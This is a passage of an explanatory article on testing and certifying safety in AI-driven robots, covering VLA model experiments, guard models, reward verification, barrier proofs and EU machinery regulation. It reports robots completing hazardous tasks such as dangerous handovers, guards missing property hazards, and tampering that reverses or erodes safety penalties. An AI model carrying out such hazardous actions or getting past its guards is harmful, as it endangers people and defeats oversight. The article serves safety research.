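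| Model | Completed the safe version | Completed the hazardous version | Came to the brink of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| VLA-Adapter | 25 | 22 | 44 |
| NORA | 28 | 23 | 50 |
| π0 | 36 | 33 | 61 |

The models that were better at the safe tasks also did more of the hazardous ones. OpenVLA-OFT has the best safety record only because it fails at nearly every task. Ranking models by completion rate alone can put them in the wrong order. In the socket task, NORA completed the hazardous version slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% versus 36%), but it came close to doing so more often (62% of trials versus 46%).

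Nobody had taught these models to refuse, so the experiment measured whether they had picked up any caution from the pictures and text they first trained on. They had picked up very little. When the researchers added an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approached a hazard and then withdrew, π0's hazardous completions fell from 33% to 4% and its approaches to the brink fell from 61% to 6%. Its success on the safe versions stayed at 36%. Most of the remaining failures were in pairs of safe and hazardous tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one.

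In tests with a real arm and a soft mannequin in place of the baby, the robot completed the dangerous handover in 82 of 100 trials before this training and in none of 100 afterwards. By the rule above, zero failures in 100 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of 3%. The withdrawal examples also seem to have covered the same hazards as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would handle hazards that nobody listed.

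The researchers also tried a guard, a separate vision-language model that judged whether to let the robot proceed. Given both the picture and the instruction, it caught 83% of hazardous scenes and wrongly stopped the robot in 14% of safe ones. Given the picture alone, it caught only 24%. It missed every hazard to property, for example letting the robot throw away valuables. Each judgment took about three seconds, so the guard updated its decision only about every 20 steps.

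*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need several layers of protection that take context into account. An article from their laboratory, GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), explains that a chatbot can refuse to describe bomb-making in practically any conversation, but a robot cannot always refuse to pour hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto a hand. The researchers propose written rules for the AI system, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that include information about safety.

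If safety depends on context, as they argue, a developer cannot test an action once and call it safe. With 50 actions, 100 objects and 20 kinds of surroundings, there are 100,000 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 30 million trials. Evidence that covers many situations at once would be far more useful.

### A few decisive questions

If a robot uses a reward function to choose its actions, a developer can test the reward function itself. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test. The test is one short set of questions that separates every acceptable robot from every unacceptable one. They count a robot as aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function.

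Their method assumes that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as seconds taken and close passes. If the robot prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, its weights w′ must satisfy

$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)\big)>0$$

where Φ is the list of feature totals for a trajectory. Each answer rules out about half of all possible weights. Brown and colleagues proved that a robot is aligned if its weights pass every such comparison between an action that is optimal under the human's reward and one that is not. Most of these comparisons are redundant, so a short list can be enough.

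In one example, a simulated robot crosses an island made of grid cells. The human's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two questions are enough to determine whether the robot's preferences match the human's: would it rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary cells, and would it rather cross ordinary cells than water?

The hot pot also needs two questions. Let the robot's score be −a for every second and −b for every close pass. Besides the 14-second long route and the 10-second short one, suppose there is a roundabout route that takes 20 seconds and stays clear of the person. A robot that prefers the long route to the roundabout one must have

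$$-14a>-20a,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a>0$$

and a robot that prefers the long route to the short one must have

$$-14a>-10a-b,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b>4a$$

| Robot | a | b | Prefers long to roundabout? | Prefers long to short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | 1 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty eroded to 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Task reward negated | −1 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Whole objective negated | −1 | −10 | No | No |

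The tester can detect both erosion and reversal from the two answers, without anyone having to stand near boiling water. A penalty that passes this test may still be too small on other errands where a shortcut saves more time, so the tester should ask about the largest time saving the robot is likely to encounter.

Brown and colleagues also proved that two tests can be enough to cover every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's complete policy in it, which is almost impossible in practice.

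People usually cannot write down their own reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from answers to questions about simulated driving. When a program with a known reward supplied the answers, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the resulting test was right 72% of the time, which is promising for a pilot but too low to certify a robot.

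The guarantee requires that the robot act rationally on the same reward that determines its answers, and that the robot and the human use the same features. If the robot's features do not include the temperature of the pot, no question about routes will reveal whether it treats hot and cold pots differently. When the tester can observe only actions, exact verification is impossible because a policy with some randomness might act differently next time.

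A VLA model trained to copy behaviour has no reward function for a developer to query. The developer could prompt it to choose between routes in text, but its answer may not predict how the robot moves.

### A bound on what the teacher might have meant

Demonstrations usually fit many rewards, and a statistical bound estimates how badly a policy could do across them. The usual approach gives each candidate reward a probability according to how well it explains the demonstrations. A program then draws N rewards at random from these probabilities and calculates the policy's loss under each:

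$$L_i=V^{*}_{R_i}-V^{\pi}_{R_i}$$

Here V* is the highest value any policy could achieve under reward R_i, and V^π is the value the tested policy would achieve. A 95% bound is a number that the loss stays below with 95% probability. The program has only a sample of the losses, but the largest of N sampled losses is at least as high as the true 95% bound with probability at least 1 − 0.95^N, which is just over 95% for 59 samples.

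In the kitchen, demonstrations of the long route establish only that the penalty for a close pass is more than 4. Suppose the developer assumes that every value between 4 and 14 is equally likely. On a new errand, a shortcut past the person saves 6 seconds. A policy that takes the shortcut loses the penalty minus 6 when the penalty is above 6, so the 95% bound on its loss is 13.5 − 6 = 7.5 points. A policy that goes the long way loses 6 minus the penalty when the penalty is below 6, so it has the better bound, 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 points.

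The weakness of this calculation is the upper limit of 14, which the developer assumed before any demonstration. A penalty of 1,000 would fit the demonstrations just as well, because the demonstrator would still have taken the long route. If the developer had assumed a range from 4 to 1,000, the shortcut's bound would be about 944 points. More demonstrations of the same errand would not correct the upper limit.

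A bound on lost points is also not a limit on harm. In their paper on the SECURE guard, Yang and colleagues call earlier high-confidence bounds of this sort promising, but object that they treat the quality of the inferred intention as a stand-in for safety and provide no way to stop the robot from taking an unsafe action. A policy that causes serious accidents can also have a small expected loss if those accidents are very rare. The bound is most useful for choosing between policies or for deciding that the robot needs more teaching before anyone uses it.

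### Proving that a learned barrier works

The strongest evidence is a proof that a guard's barrier function h separates safe states from unsafe ones and that the robot always has an action that satisfies the barrier inequality.

Training tests these requirements only at sampled states. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* notes that neural barriers therefore lack the guarantee of correctness that barriers with a built-in proof have, but are easier to design for complicated robots. Formal verification tries to provide that guarantee after training. A typical verifier divides the possible states into small regions and calculates limits on h and its rate of change that hold throughout each region. If even the worst values within those limits satisfy the requirements, the verifier has proved the barrier correct in that region.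 Otherwise it divides the region further or finds a *counterexample*, a state in which the barrier fails.

Suppose a network has learned that a loaded van is safe as long as it is more than a metre from a person, so h is the distance minus 1 metre. As in the earlier kitchen example, the inequality lets h fall at a rate of at most 2h. At a distance of 2 metres, h is 1 and may fall by at most 2 metres per second. If the van is approaching at 10 metres per second, h is falling at five times that limit. The brakes cannot slow the van instantly, so no action satisfies the inequality. Random tests might miss this counterexample if they include only slow or distant vans, but a verifier that covers the whole range of speeds and distances would find it.

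The computation needed to cover the whole range grows quickly with the number of measured quantities. If a verifier divides each quantity into 100 intervals, two quantities give 10,000 regions and six give a trillion. Better programs divide only where necessary, but the number of regions can still become too large to check. Cameras make the problem worse, because nobody has a mathematical description of every image that contains a person. The survey of VLA safety by Li and colleagues lists certified robustness for a robot's whole trajectory among the main open problems.

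Successful verification covers states that no trial reached, as long as the robot always carries out the guard's decision and behaves as the model predicts.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

A proof that a network meets its specification does not show that the specification matches what the teacher meant. SECURE, for example, depends on its users to show near-dangerous states on every side of the danger. Suppose a user moves an arm towards the robot only from the front. The robot could still hit the user from the side, even if a verifier proved that h is negative in every state the user showed and that the robot never enters any of them.

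The learned barrier can also forbid a harmless place that the expert had no reason to visit. A proof that the robot obeys the barrier then guarantees that it never goes there, which makes the robot less useful but no safer.

If somebody swaps the safe and unsafe labels before training, a verifier that uses the same labels cannot detect the swap. It might correctly prove that a robot that starts close to the person never moves away, and so certify the reversed constraint.

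Only people can judge whether the rule is the right one. A developer could show the teacher 300 random states from just inside the network's learned boundary. If the teacher accepts all of them, the developer can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that the teacher would reject at most 1% of such states. This check is a set of trials, so even a robot with a proven guard needs some evidence from trials, which is the weakest kind.

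### What a change invalidates

All of this evidence describes a particular version of the robot. How much of it survives an update depends on what the update changes.

| Change | Trials of the whole robot | Answers about its reward | Proof about the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task reward or cost | Repeat | Ask again | Still holds |
| New training data for the policy | Repeat | Ask again | Still holds |
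| Fine-tuned or compressed policy weights | Repeat | Ask again if the policy supplied them | Still holds |
| New guard weights or threshold | Repeat | Still hold | Prove again |
| Different brakes, load or camera | Repeat | Check that the questions still suffice | Prove again |

Developers need to recalculate a statistical bound after a change to the demonstrations, the policy or the robot's movement. The proof for the guard still holds after most changes to the policy because it does not depend on the policy. But it does depend on the guard, so it gives little assurance if developers change the guard whenever it blocks the policy.

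Trial results are the first evidence to go out of date when a robot is updated. An owner who updates a robot every month and wants a bound of 1% each time needs 300 new clean runs a month. Reusing a fixed set of tests makes it easier to spot a sudden loss of caution, but developers may gradually tune the robot to those tests, so some should be new each time. The set should include the takeover test for prohibited tasks and, for a robot that learns from recordings, the wrong-reward test. Developers should repeat all the tests after compressing the weights, even though compression adds no data, because it brought back some of the unsafe behaviour that *VLA-Forget* had removed.

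An integrity check can show when a robot needs to be tested again. A program calculates a short fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) from the robot's files and compares it with the fingerprint of the version that passed the tests. Changing one minus sign, or one weight out of seven billion, produces a different fingerprint. As with the robots in the button experiment, the check must cover both the safety score and the code that uses it.

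A matching fingerprint proves that nothing has changed since testing, but not that the tested version was safe. An attacker who can also replace the stored fingerprint can defeat the check, so the fingerprint should be stored where the people who update the robot cannot alter it. If a robot keeps learning in use, its fingerprint changes constantly for legitimate reasons. Its developers could freeze the guard, check only the guard's fingerprint, and treat the rest of the software as untested.

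### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027. Until then manufacturers must follow the older Machinery Directive, and DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the German accident insurers, says that they can't choose between the two at any point. The regulation excludes most household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, so it may not apply to a kitchen robot sold for homes, but it would probably apply to the same robot in a restaurant.

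Under the regulation, software sold separately to perform a safety function can count as a safety component, and a learned guard could meet this definition. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess both machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and machines that contain such systems. It is less clear whether this wording covers a guard that learned from people but no longer changes. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* gives the wording a broad reading that covers AI-based safety systems.

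CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the farm-machinery industry, lists two additional duties. Manufacturers must consider in their risk assessment how a self-evolving machine will behave after its sale, and safety software must record data each time it makes a decision. Those records would help investigators determine whether a guard failed to detect a person or the robot did not respond to the guard.

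An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must write these requirements into the regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without them for up to a year and a half, though its general safety requirements will be in force. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because it takes AI safety components in machines out of the AI Act's direct scope.

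ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has a new 2025 edition, with one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. Following a standard is voluntary. But once the EU has published a reference to a European harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it counts under the Machinery Regulation as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer could rely on ISO 10218 in this way for a learned safety function only if the EU had published a reference to its European version and that version covered the function. Even then, the standard would not be enough for a household robot, because it is for industrial robots.

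Some of the regulation's general requirements are directly relevant to reversal and erosion. Manufacturers must protect machines against corruption, including software tampering. If a machine loses its network connection, its protective devices must stay fully effective or stop the machine, and it must not drop what it is holding. A robot built to the 2018 version of Vanderelst and Winfield's proposal would probably break this requirement, because it would lose its ethical rules whenever it lost contact with a server.

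The regulation also covers changes after sale, but its test is narrower than the technical one. A physical or digital change is a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either added protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine's conformity assessed again.

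Fine-tuning that slightly weakens a robot's caution would invalidate its earlier trials, yet it might not meet this definition. Even a reversed sign is debatable, because the obvious remedy is to change the sign back rather than add a protective device. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who become responsible as manufacturers if they make any modification that might affect compliance. A private owner who substantially modifies a robot for personal use does not take on the manufacturer's duties.
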